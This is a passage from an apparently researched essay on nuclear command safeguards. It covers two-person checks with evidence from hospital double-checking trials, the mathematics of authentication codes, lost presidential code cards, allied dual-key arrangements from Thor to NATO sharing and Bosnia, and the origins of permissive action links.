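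Other critics questioned the comparison itself. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) reports that George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone, and that Yellman thought Sagan overstated the dangers. In Ghaffarzadegan's own computer simulation, insiders made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence alone didn't cause a failure, but it left the system with less margin when a shared fault appeared. The model was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that his mechanisms are coherent but not how common they are.

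Bunn proposed measuring performance in exercises with mock attackers, but warned that these tests could hide shirking because guards know when a test is happening.

### What hospitals have learned about double-checking

Hospitals have measured some of these effects. Many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces this practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering.

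An early comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but the researchers doubted that the difference mattered much. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them randomized, and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking worked. Staff followed the double-checking policy between 52% and 97% of the time.

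Even a check that takes place may not be independent. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Where policy required independent checks, nurses did them only 1% of the time. In 93% of cases they shared information, for example by naming the drug before the second nurse looked at it. The error rate was about the same with these checks as without them. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure.

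Repetition may make a required check feel pointless. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on watching and interviewing hospital staff, a nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

The most direct test of independence is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized simulation. In it, 82 nurses worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions, with single checks in one part and independent double checks in the other. The 1,160 doses gave them 640 chances to catch a planted error.

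| Nurses | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Less experienced nurses clearly didn't benefit, though their apparent decline could be due to chance. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which is consistent with shirking. Double-checking also added about five minutes per set of medications.

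These figures allow a rough test of the independence assumption. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors, so two equally careful, independent nurses would miss about 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, so adding a second nurse brought about half the expected benefit. In the beta-factor model, that would mean about 60% of misses had a common cause. Some of the shortfall must come from reduced effort, and some errors are hard for everyone to see. Still, the one-tenth figure in the launch example may be optimistic.

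How well checks work also depends on the type of error. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues with 43 pairs of nurses, summarized in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it every time. For a wrong dose calculation, the rates were 9% and 33%. In another study in the same summary, the second nurse had a checklist. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the list didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did.

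Time pressure could remove even these gains. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing that it was wrong.

Launch crews differ from nurses in ways that could make a second person more or less effective. Comparing a code with a sealed card is closer to spotting a wrong vial than to calculating a dose, so a second officer may catch most accidental mismatches. The launch equipment also requires the second officer to act, whereas a busy nurse can just sign a form. But nurses check real doses every day, while crews handle launch orders only in drills. The hospital trials also tested honest mistakes, so they don't show how well a second person would stop a saboteur, and stopping saboteurs is a large part of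 the nuclear rule's purpose.

The findings about independence probably transfer best to launch crews, because they concern how people behave when they share a task. They suggest having each officer check the message before hearing the other's answer, giving each a list of exactly what to compare, and not pairing two beginners. An air force could adapt the nursing trials' method by planting invalid messages in drills and recording how often each officer and each pair accepts one. Officers would probably do better in these drills than on ordinary duty, because in a drill they are awake and expecting a test, while some real crews have slept on shift.

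## Proving that a launch order is genuine

A second officer can stop a false launch order only with a way to recognize that it is false. Under US procedure, staff in the Pentagon war room authenticate the person giving the order, and launch crews at the other end of the chain authenticate the message.

### A card at each end

The president's card, known as the biscuit, is about the size of an index card. According to Knight-Boyle, it is plastic and carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. Some presidents carry it themselves, while others leave it in the football with the military aide.

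The crews' card is part of the military's Sealed Authenticator System. It stays sealed until launch officers need it to check an order, because any officer who had already read the code could write a message that would pass as genuine.

Authentication is evidence of where an order came from, and authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it. The unlock code only enables the equipment to carry out a launch, so it neither authenticates nor authorizes the order.

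| Code | Who holds it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| President's card | The president or the aide | The caller has the president's card |
| Authentication code in the order | Command centers, with a matching card in each crew's safe | The message came from somebody with the command centers' codes |
| Unlock code | Command centers | The equipment will accept a launch command |

A president who has lost the card can give an authorized order but can't prove that it is authorized. If a war room officer sent an order without the president's authority, its authentication codes would still match. Checking the unlock code wouldn't reveal that the order was unauthorized because, as Blair notes, the same command centers hold both the unlock and authentication codes.

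A weapon can't directly test whether its use has been authorized. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes the US rule that a warhead may detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorized its use, the weapon has sensed the physical conditions of a real delivery, and the officer in command has signaled a clear intent to use it. In early weapons, entering the right four-digit code met the authorization requirement, whether or not the person entering it had permission.

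### How small a forger's chance can be

The mathematics of this problem began with *Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974), which imagines a casino manager who reports less than the slot machines took and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that encodes the day's takings using a secret key and punches the result onto paper tape. The manager mails the tape to the owner and could replace it with a false one. The manager knows how the device works and what the machine really took, but not the key. The owner wants a code that makes a false tape likely to be detected.

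Much of the later theory came from Gustavus Simmons at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Anderson, nuclear command and control drove the development of one-time authentication codes, which use each key only once. *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (Simmons, 1985) describes two ways a forger can attack. In impersonation, the forger sends a message when the commander has sent nothing. In substitution, the forger intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with a different one. Simmons assumed that the forger knows the whole system except the key in use.

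A code can make an order hard to forge from scratch but give no protection against someone altering a genuine one. In Anderson's example, a commander sends a number from 000 to 999. Under the secret key, even numbers mean "attack Russia", odd numbers mean "attack China", and a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. A forger who doesn't know the key has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing the right remainder. But a forger who intercepts the number 12 and knows that it means Russia can always redirect the attack to China by adding 337, because the result, 349, is odd and leaves the same remainder.

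There is a limit to how well any code can do against both attacks. Suppose there are *N* equally likely keys, and a particular message would be valid under *k* of them. A forger who sends that message out of the blue succeeds with probability *k/N*. If the commander has already sent it, the forger knows that the key is one of those *k*. The forger can pick the likeliest one and use it to encode a different order, which works with probability at least 1/*k*. Multiplying the two chances gives

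P(impersonation) × P(substitution) ≥ (k/N) × (1/k) = 1/N

The product of the two chances is at least 1/N, so at least one of them must be 1/√N or more. A sensible forger will choose the better attack, and so will succeed with a chance of at least 1/√N. Simmons credits Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane with finding this limit first, under slightly narrower conditions.

The square root of 10,000 is 100, so with 10,000 keys the forger's best chance is at least 1 in 100. Many people would expect 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens when a designer tries to make one of the attacks less likely to succeed.

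| Keys under which a given message is valid | Chance of impersonation | Lowest possible chance of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

The first row describes an ordinary four-digit password sent with an order. It is hard to guess, but anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different order.

Johansson, in *Authentication codes*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a code that reaches the limit. It uses straight lines, as Shamir's secret sharing does. The key is a pair of secret numbers, *a* and *b*, and each possible order has a number, *s*. The commander sends the order with a short tag:

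tag = a + b × s (mod 101)

There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible keys. If *a* is 23 and *b* is 58, order 1 has the tag 81. For order 2 the sum is 139, and subtracting 101 gives the tag 38. A forger who intercepts order 1 with its tag knows only that *a* and *b* add up to 81, modulo 101. That leaves 101 possible keys, and each gives a different tag for order 2. The forger's chance of picking the right tag is 1 in 101, which is exactly 1/√10,201.

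This protection doesn't depend on how powerful the forger's computer is, but each key can protect only one order. If the commander uses the same key for two orders, a forger who sees both tags can subtract one from the other to find *b*, and then work out *a*. Ordinary message authentication codes, which banks and websites use, can protect many messages with one key, but they are secure only if the forger lacks the computing power to break them.

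The limit also assumes that a forger gets only one attempt. A forger who could try ten different tags on a crew would have about a 10% chance of guessing the right one. Crews therefore need a rule for what to do after a message fails the test, and someone should report the failure as a warning.

### Why a slow radio link needs a short code

By the square-root rule, reducing the forger's chance to one in a million takes at least a million million keys. Twelve decimal digits are enough to specify one of them. The key can stay on a card in a safe, so its length matters much less than the length of the tag, which the commander has to transmit with the order. With the straight-line code, the tag would be about six digits long.

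Every design has to send those extra characters. Johansson also gives a lower limit on the chance of impersonation, which is the number of possible orders divided by the number of possible messages. If a commander has 100 possible orders and wants a forger to have at most a 1% chance of success, there must be at least 10,000 possible messages. A longer key won't help if the messages are too short to allow that many.

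The length of an authentication code matters most for submarines. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals, so a submerged crew has to listen at very low frequencies, which carry little information per second. The US Navy's extremely-low-frequency system, which closed in 2004, was the most extreme case and reportedly took about 15 minutes to send three letters. Three letters can form 17,576 combinations, or about 14 bits, so the link carried roughly one bit a minute. Each bit added to an authentication code at best halves a forger's chance of success, and would have taken about a minute to send. A code that cut that chance to one in a million would have taken about 20 minutes by itself. The Navy mostly used the system to call submarines up to a depth where they could receive a faster signal.

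The very-low-frequency links that carry full messages are much faster, at tens or hundreds of bits a second. At 50 bits a second, a 150-character order with five bits per character takes 15 seconds. That is quick enough, but the sender may have to repeat the order because of static or jamming, and each extra character makes it more likely that noise will corrupt the message.

Protection against noise also conflicts with protection against forgery. Simmons pointed out that both require extra characters but use them in opposite ways. An error-correcting code keeps likely garbled versions close to the original so that the receiver can repair them. An authentication code scatters a forger's best alterations across all possible messages so that most of them fail. If a crew has to match a six-digit code but may overlook one wrong digit, it will accept 55 codes instead of one, the correct code plus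 54 with a single wrong digit (six positions times nine wrong values). A forger's blind guess is then 55 times as likely to succeed.

People limit the length of codes too. Anderson reports that US weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable under battlefield conditions.

### Envelopes in the Pacific

All these calculations assume that the forger doesn't have the key. Around 1960, Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied how US forces in the Pacific handled their codes. He described his findings in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*.

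According to Ellsberg, pilots were supposed to check the code in an attack order against a card in a sealed envelope. But many aircraft shared the same code, and it rarely changed. A pilot who opened the envelope without orders would therefore know what to transmit to convince other pilots that they had been ordered to attack.

A shared code let a commander send one short message to everybody. With separate codes, the commander would have had to send each aircraft its own authenticator over links that were already poor. But sharing a code also created a risk of common-cause failure, since one opened envelope could defeat the check for every crew that used that code.

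The command posts had a similar weakness. Two officers were supposed to be on duty at all times, so that neither could authenticate an order and pass it on alone. Ellsberg found that one officer was often alone, especially at night. The officers worried that a genuine order might arrive while a colleague was away, so they had made sure that either of them could do the whole job alone. Feaver's paradox of control predicts this kind of workaround.

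Ellsberg reported that contact between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day, and that Eisenhower had authorized the Pacific commander to use nuclear weapons if communications were down.

Later declassified documents, including Eisenhower's pre-delegation instructions, support the last claim well. Knight-Boyle also quotes a January 1961 memo in which McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a subordinate commander facing substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war without him. The memo may not be fully independent evidence, because Ellsberg wrote that he briefed Bundy in the administration's first weeks.

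The evidence for the envelopes and the lone duty officers is weaker. Anderson quotes a report to Kennedy from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that described very loose American custody of nuclear weapons at bases in Germany and Turkey. This makes lax practice in the Pacific easier to believe, but it concerns different bases and a different safeguard. Ellsberg published his account more than half a century after his visits, and he had lost the nuclear documents he once copied. His description of the duty officers is credible first-hand testimony, but the public record doesn't confirm it in detail.

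There is better evidence that people in nuclear units replace official checks with easier ones. In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Anderson lists the checks that should have caught the mistake, including one that required a driver to call in the missiles' identification numbers to a control center. The driver did so, but nobody there compared the numbers with anything. The airmen had been using their own informal checklist.

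### Lost cards

Presidents have also had trouble with their part of the system. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes several mishaps with the biscuit and the football. The best-known stories about the biscuit vary in reliability.

The least supported story of a president losing his authentication card is that Jimmy Carter sent his to the dry cleaners in a suit. It is usually told without a named witness. Kos and Gibbons cite unnamed reports, while Knight-Boyle treats it as a rumor. ABC News, quoted in The Week's *Did Bill Clinton lose America's nuclear launch codes?*, called it an "old story".

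The story about Ronald Reagan is stronger because it belongs to a well-documented emergency. After a gunman shot him in March 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes, and the card went with them. Kos and Gibbons say it ended up in a plastic bag with the clothes, but Knight-Boyle, citing Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere*, says the FBI later recovered it from a hospital trash can.

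Two officials have said that Bill Clinton lost his card. General Hugh Shelton, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 2010 autobiography that it was missing for several months in 2000. Shelton said the official who regularly came to inspect the card had accepted an aide's assurance that the president had it but was too busy to be disturbed. Robert Patterson, a military aide who carried the football, said that Clinton admitted losing the card when Patterson came to replace it. But Patterson dated this to 1998, as the Monica Lewinsky scandal was breaking, and told the story in a book that The Week calls an anti-Clinton polemic. Another former aide suggested that Clinton might have lost the card twice. The evidence for the loss is fairly good, but the date remains uncertain.

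Shelton's account is hard to reconcile with a code that changes every day. If somebody had to give the president a new card each morning, the loss could not have gone unnoticed for months. Either each card covered a longer period, or the routine was much looser then.

A missing card is more likely to delay a genuine order than to let a stranger give a false one. Anyone who found it would still have to reach the war room and pass for the president in a conversation with officers and, usually, advisers. The military also seems to have a backup. After rioters came close to Vice President Mike Pence's football on January 6, 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that there is a procedure to preserve presidential authority if a football is lost or stolen. Most of that report is still classified.

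If officers can accept a president's order without the card, an impostor may be able to use the same backup procedure. Without a backup, a president who left the card in a suit sent to the dry cleaner could be unable to order a launch. The public doesn't know how the Pentagon balances these risks.

The 1981 shooting also showed that, although a card can help identify a caller, somebody still has to know whether that caller has the authority to give the order. With Reagan in the hospital and Vice President George H. W. Bush away in Texas, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters, "I am in charge here, in the White House", wrongly placing himself next in line after the vice president. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered bomber crews to stay in their alert areas, and he and Haig argued over whether he had raised the country's alert level. The next day, Weinberger sent the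 White House a copy of the directive on who could command the forces.

### What a matching code leaves open

Simmons's theory assumes that the sender and the receiver trust each other completely. He called this unrealistic for most commercial uses, where either side might cheat. It is a strong assumption for launch control too, because the mathematics can't protect a crew from misuse of the codes inside a command center.

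Each backup command post that holds the codes is another place from which someone could send an unauthorized order with valid codes. Blair reports that the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, carries everything needed to issue a launch order and send it directly to the forces.

A matching code, even from an honest command center, doesn't show the crew whether the order is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order to turn his key came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from the course and later discharged him.

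## Sharing control between allied governments

The officers who authenticate and carry out an American launch order all answer to one government. A dual-key arrangement also requires a second government to consent. Two launch officers checking the same message should reach the same conclusion, but an ally can refuse an order it knows is genuine because it thinks the strike is a mistake. Few other launch safeguards can stop an unwise order, but an ally's veto can also block a justified strike.

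### Thor and Jupiter

In February 1958 Britain agreed to take American Thor missiles, which could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, explain how the two countries divided control of the 60 missiles. Royal Air Force crews operated them, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Launch orders came down separate chains from Strategic Air Command and the British Air Ministry. The British officer's key launched the missile, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the American detachment with the first squadron ran its own communications, so it didn't depend on the British to tell it that Washington had released the warheads.

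Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the Thor missiles. They estimated that getting the missiles ready would take 24 hours if the warheads were at the main bases and 57 hours if they were at one central store. With warheads already fitted, it would take 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' notice of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 officials decided to keep the warheads on the missiles.

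That decision left the American key as the main barrier between an RAF crew and a usable weapon. US law required American custody, and Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that holding one firing key was a strained basis for claiming it. The British also had a firing key, so by the same reasoning they could claim exclusive custody.

In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault on every missile. Twigge and Scott think it is just possible that a British crew could have armed its missiles without American consent, but almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched without the British, because only one American took part in the launch procedure. Formally, each government had a veto, but Britain's was stronger because its people did nearly all the work.

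The United States also sent 30 Jupiter missiles to Italy and 15 to Turkey. Under a division similar to Thor's, the host country took over the missiles and Americans kept the warheads and a key. The Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, whereas Thor was a direct arrangement between London and Washington. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. American officials worried more that an ally would fire without them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the US commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiters rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

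### Armed aircraft and one sentry

Some allied aircraft had less protection than the missiles. They stood near the runway on "quick reaction alert", with American bombs attached and allied pilots ready to take off within minutes.

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later described finding a fully armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, where the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* repeats a version, with admittedly hazy details, in which the plane was German or Turkish. Gizmodo places the scene at a German base and reports that Agnew advised the guard to shoot at the weapons if he was ever worried.

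Agnew told the story years afterward and may have embellished the dialogue, but the conditions he described are much better documented. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, also visited an alert site, and a declassified record published by the National Security Archive describes an armed aircraft there in a marked area guarded by a sentry. A State Department appraisal from about February 1961 reports that the committee called American custody "fictional" and doubted that NATO's alert procedures complied with US law.

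Sharing nuclear weapons with allies posed a legal problem because Congress still expected the United States to keep possession of them until war began, even though it had relaxed the rules in 1958 to let allies train with them. N.Z. Press Association's *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that officials had left the impression that warheads would stay under a separate American lock until an attack. Within months the Pentagon was mounting the warheads on allied weapons.

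In a closed session (transcribed in Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, objected that the Atomic Energy Act regulated "possession" and "transfer" but never defined "custody", the word officials relied on. He could accept that the United States still possessed a warhead when an ally had only the missile, but found this much harder to accept for a bomb on an allied aircraft at the end of a runway. If the military needed such arrangements, he wanted Congress to consider changing the law rather than let an "illegal fiction" develop. The Eisenhower administration had refused to propose a law on joint possession, partly because such a law might limit American freedom of action.

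The American right to refuse was weak in practice, whatever the law required. If a pilot tried to leave without permission, the sentry's only way to stop the plane was to open fire. The sentry also had to know that Washington had refused, but the inspectors found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris.

The military accepted this because an aircraft that had to collect its bomb from a bunker might never take off in a surprise attack. Committee members also took that argument seriously. They worried that allied indecision might delay a strike that the United States wanted, and they suggested a complete second communications network so that American and NATO orders could travel separately. The State Department listed the six arrangements that the committee wanted the government to consider, which ranged from complete American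 possession, through storing warheads apart from their carriers, to giving the weapons to individual allies.

Kennedy also doubted that the controls were lawful. He stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until there were plans for better controls, and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for these weapons. By 1965, according to the N.Z. Press Association, at least two Americans guarded each armed aircraft, and allied pilots couldn't enter the cockpit without the guards' approval.

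Officials had never publicly conceded a problem. In March 1962 a British minister told Parliament that warheads remained in the "constant physical custody" of American detachments (Hansard, 1962). An American standing beside a bomb may fit that description, so anyone judging such an arrangement should ask what the custodian can physically prevent.

### A key or a promise for cruise missiles

The next large dispute was about the host country's right to refuse. In 1979 NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in Europe if arms talks with Moscow failed, and Britain agreed to take 160, which the United States would own and operate. Britain's say rested on a 1952 communiqué that made the use of American bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision". Murphy and Dean (1958) set out the procedures in a secret agreement they signed for the two governments.

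In a Commons debate in February 1983, William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who supported NATO's decision, argued for a physical key (Hansard 1983). Under his definition, no one could launch a missile or arm its warhead unless both the president and the prime minister explicitly decided to. The two decisions would be sent separately, and personnel from each country would carry them out in the firing system. He noted that the old communiqué referred to using bases, whereas the Thor agreement had referred to launching missiles. David Penhaligon, a Liberal, said that a maverick president could physically fire the missiles whatever the British government did.

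Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, replied that joint decision meant more than consultation and that every government since the 1950s had found it satisfactory. He said that in NATO's existing dual-key systems, which didn't necessarily include a physical lock, one country owned and operated the missile, aircraft or gun and the other owned the warhead. Britain would therefore have to buy the cruise missiles to get its own key. In a later answer in Hansard, Blaker put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years, and the government said it would also need more than 1,000 extra personnel. Penhaligon thought it strange to save money on this when the government could find £10 billion for Trident submarines and missiles.

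In private, the main objection to asking for a key was political rather than financial. The UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), the secret minutes of a ministers' meeting on March 8, records the argument. The missiles were meant to convince Moscow that America would fight for Europe, and demanding a key would make Britain seem more anxious to restrain the United States than to be sure of its help. Italy would then want a key too. West Germany couldn't have one for domestic political reasons, and it had agreed to take missiles only if another European country did so on similar terms. The NATO plan could collapse, and American cooperation on Trident might suffer.

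Ministers also thought a president was very unlikely to break the understanding, because if he expected London to refuse, he could use other weapons that were entirely under American control. This is a fair argument, but it also shows the limits of the key that Rodgers wanted, which could prevent a nuclear launch from Britain but not an American launch from somewhere else.

The ministers considered a middle course, in which the prime minister's consent would go to the base through British channels and an order to fire would not be valid until that consent arrived. This would have given the people at the base some evidence that the British government had agreed. With only a promise between leaders, the crew has to rely on its own superiors' word that the other government has consented. A promise also offers no protection against a forged order or a crew acting alone, which a separate British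 key might have stopped.

The missiles were safest when dispersed from their bases, but Britain also wanted a say in moving them. The Americans replied that dispersal was a protective measure and that a military commander had to be free to order it. The two sides moved toward a compromise requiring British agreement except in an emergency. UK Cabinet minutes from March 28 record the defence secretary's suggestion that RAF officers travelling with the missiles be instructed, without the Americans' knowledge, to report any dispersal at once. This would give London time to object, but no means of stopping the move.

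The same minutes describe Thor as an "unhelpful precedent". Ministers knew that only a key was likely to satisfy the public fully, but they sought a stronger public promise instead. In July 1983, as NZPA-Reuter's *'Dual key' for U.K. cruises* reported, the government announced that nobody would launch nuclear weapons from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. Officials said no government had published the arrangement so explicitly before. Margaret Thatcher wrote in a letter that December (10 Downing Street, 1983) that President Reagan had made clear the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto".

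The promise didn't persuade most of the public. In a November 1983 poll, 94% of Britons wanted dual control, and 74% still wanted it at the quoted price, according to a newspaper story in the Papers Past archive. *Cruise opposition up* (The Press, 1984) reported a poll in which 65% did not trust the United States even to consult Britain before using the missiles. Parliament backed the deployment anyway, and the missiles arrived without a British key.

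### NATO's shared bombs

The arrangement Blaker described, with one country's warhead on another country's aircraft, is still the basis of NATO nuclear sharing. As of 2025, Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands kept aircraft and pilots ready to deliver American B61 bombs, and Turkey also hosted the bombs. Outside analysts estimated there were about 100 in Europe. American units keep custody of them in peacetime. Kristensen's 2005 report *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* lists the American munitions support squadrons stationed at allied air bases for this purpose, along with the storage system for the bombs.

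NATO says that a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. The country supplying the aircraft can also block a mission in practice, because its own pilots would fly it. The United States can physically prevent a mission as well as refuse to authorize it, because US personnel hold the bombs and the bombs have coded locks.

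These consents don't all have the same force. Without the president's authorization, allied pilots have no usable bomb. If the host government refuses, its own aircraft stay on the ground, but the United States can still use its own forces. The planning group works by consensus, so in principle one reluctant member could delay a NATO decision. No public source explains how 31 governments would reach consensus under attack, or what would happen if an American president decided not to wait for them.

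Britain has chosen to rejoin this system by supplying aircraft. Westminster Brief's *UK Nuclear Deterrent* records Commons questions in June 2025 about a report that the government wanted American jets able to carry tactical nuclear weapons. Later that month the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain would own the aircraft and the United States would own the bombs, much as they divided ownership for Thor.

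### Two keys over Bosnia

No government has ever used a nuclear dual-key system to launch weapons in war. The best-documented test of shared consent under pressure involved conventional bombs in Bosnia, where the United Nations had peacekeepers and NATO had aircraft. From 1993 to 1995, both organizations had to agree before NATO could attack.

The procedure was slow from the start. In March 1994 the peacekeepers made their first request for close air support, meaning air attacks on forces firing at them. Approval took so long that the aircraft never attacked.

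The most serious failure came at Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area protected by a lightly armed Dutch battalion. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces advanced on the town, and the Dutch repeatedly asked for air support. According to the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, the Dutch believed on the morning of July 11 that air attacks were imminent, while officers higher up were still waiting for a proper request. NATO planes that had been in the air since early morning ran low on fuel and returned to Italy. The UN's senior officials approved the attacks shortly after noon, and two bombs fell at about 2:40 p.m., too late to save the town. The Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, and the attacks stopped. Over the following days Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys.

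NATO's key caused little of this delay. On the UN side, a request had to pass from the battalion through headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, so the UN's single key was really several steps in series. If four offices each pass on 90% of valid requests in time, only about 66% get through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), even before the other organization makes its decision.

Besides the paperwork, UN officials' reluctance to use air power was part of the problem. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General who issued the report, had been head of UN peacekeeping in 1995, and he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had been deeply reluctant to use it. They feared that the UN would become a party to the war, that aid deliveries would stop and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. They also doubted that they could stop a bombing campaign once they had turned their key. The UN key had worked as a veto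 should, but the officials holding it had judged badly. The report concludes that close air support at Srebrenica was clearly justified even on the narrowest reading of the peacekeepers' mandate.

Defenders of the dual-key arrangement, including Yasushi Akashi, the UN's chief representative in the former Yugoslavia, argued that the organization with vulnerable people on the ground had to have a say. There was good evidence for this in May 1995, when Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after NATO bombed ammunition stores near the Bosnian Serb capital. The United States, which pressed hardest for bombing, had no ground troops among the peacekeepers. A single NATO key would have made decisions faster, but governments with no soldiers at risk could then have made decisions that endangered other governments' soldiers.

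After Srebrenica, air strikes still required both the UN and NATO keys, but the Secretary-General gave his authority over the UN key to the UN military commander. Peacekeepers also left some of their most exposed positions, which gave the Serbs fewer potential hostages. On August 28 a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. General Rupert Smith, who held the UN key while his superior was away, and NATO's regional commander, Admiral Leighton Smith, agreed to air strikes. The bombing began on August 30.

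## Locking the weapon with a code

An American key could stop an ally from firing a nuclear missile only while an American held it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that in 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon weapons official, told former secretary of state Dean Acheson about a congressman who had found the US key hanging on a control room wall. Stern and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wanted a lock on the weapon itself that would open only with a code. This became the permissive action link, or PAL. Unlike a key or a sentry, the code can stay hundreds of miles from the weapon until someone in authority sends it.

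### Kennedy's order

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who had toured allied bases in 1960, described a coded lock for nuclear weapons in a memo in January 1961. A small decoder inside the weapon would prevent arming until it received the correct code, which officials could change. Palevsky's *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (2005) covers the military's opposition to the lock and Agnew's work on it with Don Cotter, later the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Two custodians would each know half of a four-digit code.

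*Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), a memo by the State Department lawyer John Pender, describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded when Stern proposed a similar device. They distrusted anything that might bypass the chain of command, and they argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Pender replied that this assumed what they had to prove. He also suspected, from the general tone of their paper, that units in the field would fire when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. Pender worked for a rival department and may have read the chiefs uncharitably, but his worry fits what later emerged about pre-delegation.

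Some officers supported permissive links. In October 1961, a task force under General Earle Partridge reported that the links would strengthen controls against unauthorized use and deserved priority, according to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*.

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and the Wiesner review that led to it. Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty.

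| Purpose of the lock | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop one deranged person | Existing safeguards did part of this; the lock would probably be decisive |
| Meet legal and political requirements for US control | Outside the scope of his review |
| Stop unauthorized use by US or allied forces in a crisis or in combat | The lock would certainly deter it |
| Make a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it by force | Not fully achievable without more work on weapons that destroy themselves |

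He then gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost about $3 million. The widest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, for both American and allied forces, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest option in June 1962. The order did not cover weapons based in the United States.

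Wiesner expected no loss of reliability from the lock itself because it was simple. The weapon would fail if the code didn't arrive, but he called that a problem of communication and management. If circumstances demanded it, leaders could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon and restore the old level of readiness. This option made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that a locked weapon could be under no more central control than before.

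### Why the services came around

The services eventually accepted PALs because commanders could disperse locked weapons more freely. Weapons in a few guarded depots are easy to destroy or capture, and scattering them in a crisis makes both harder. But scattering unlocked weapons leaves more of them with small units far from senior officers.

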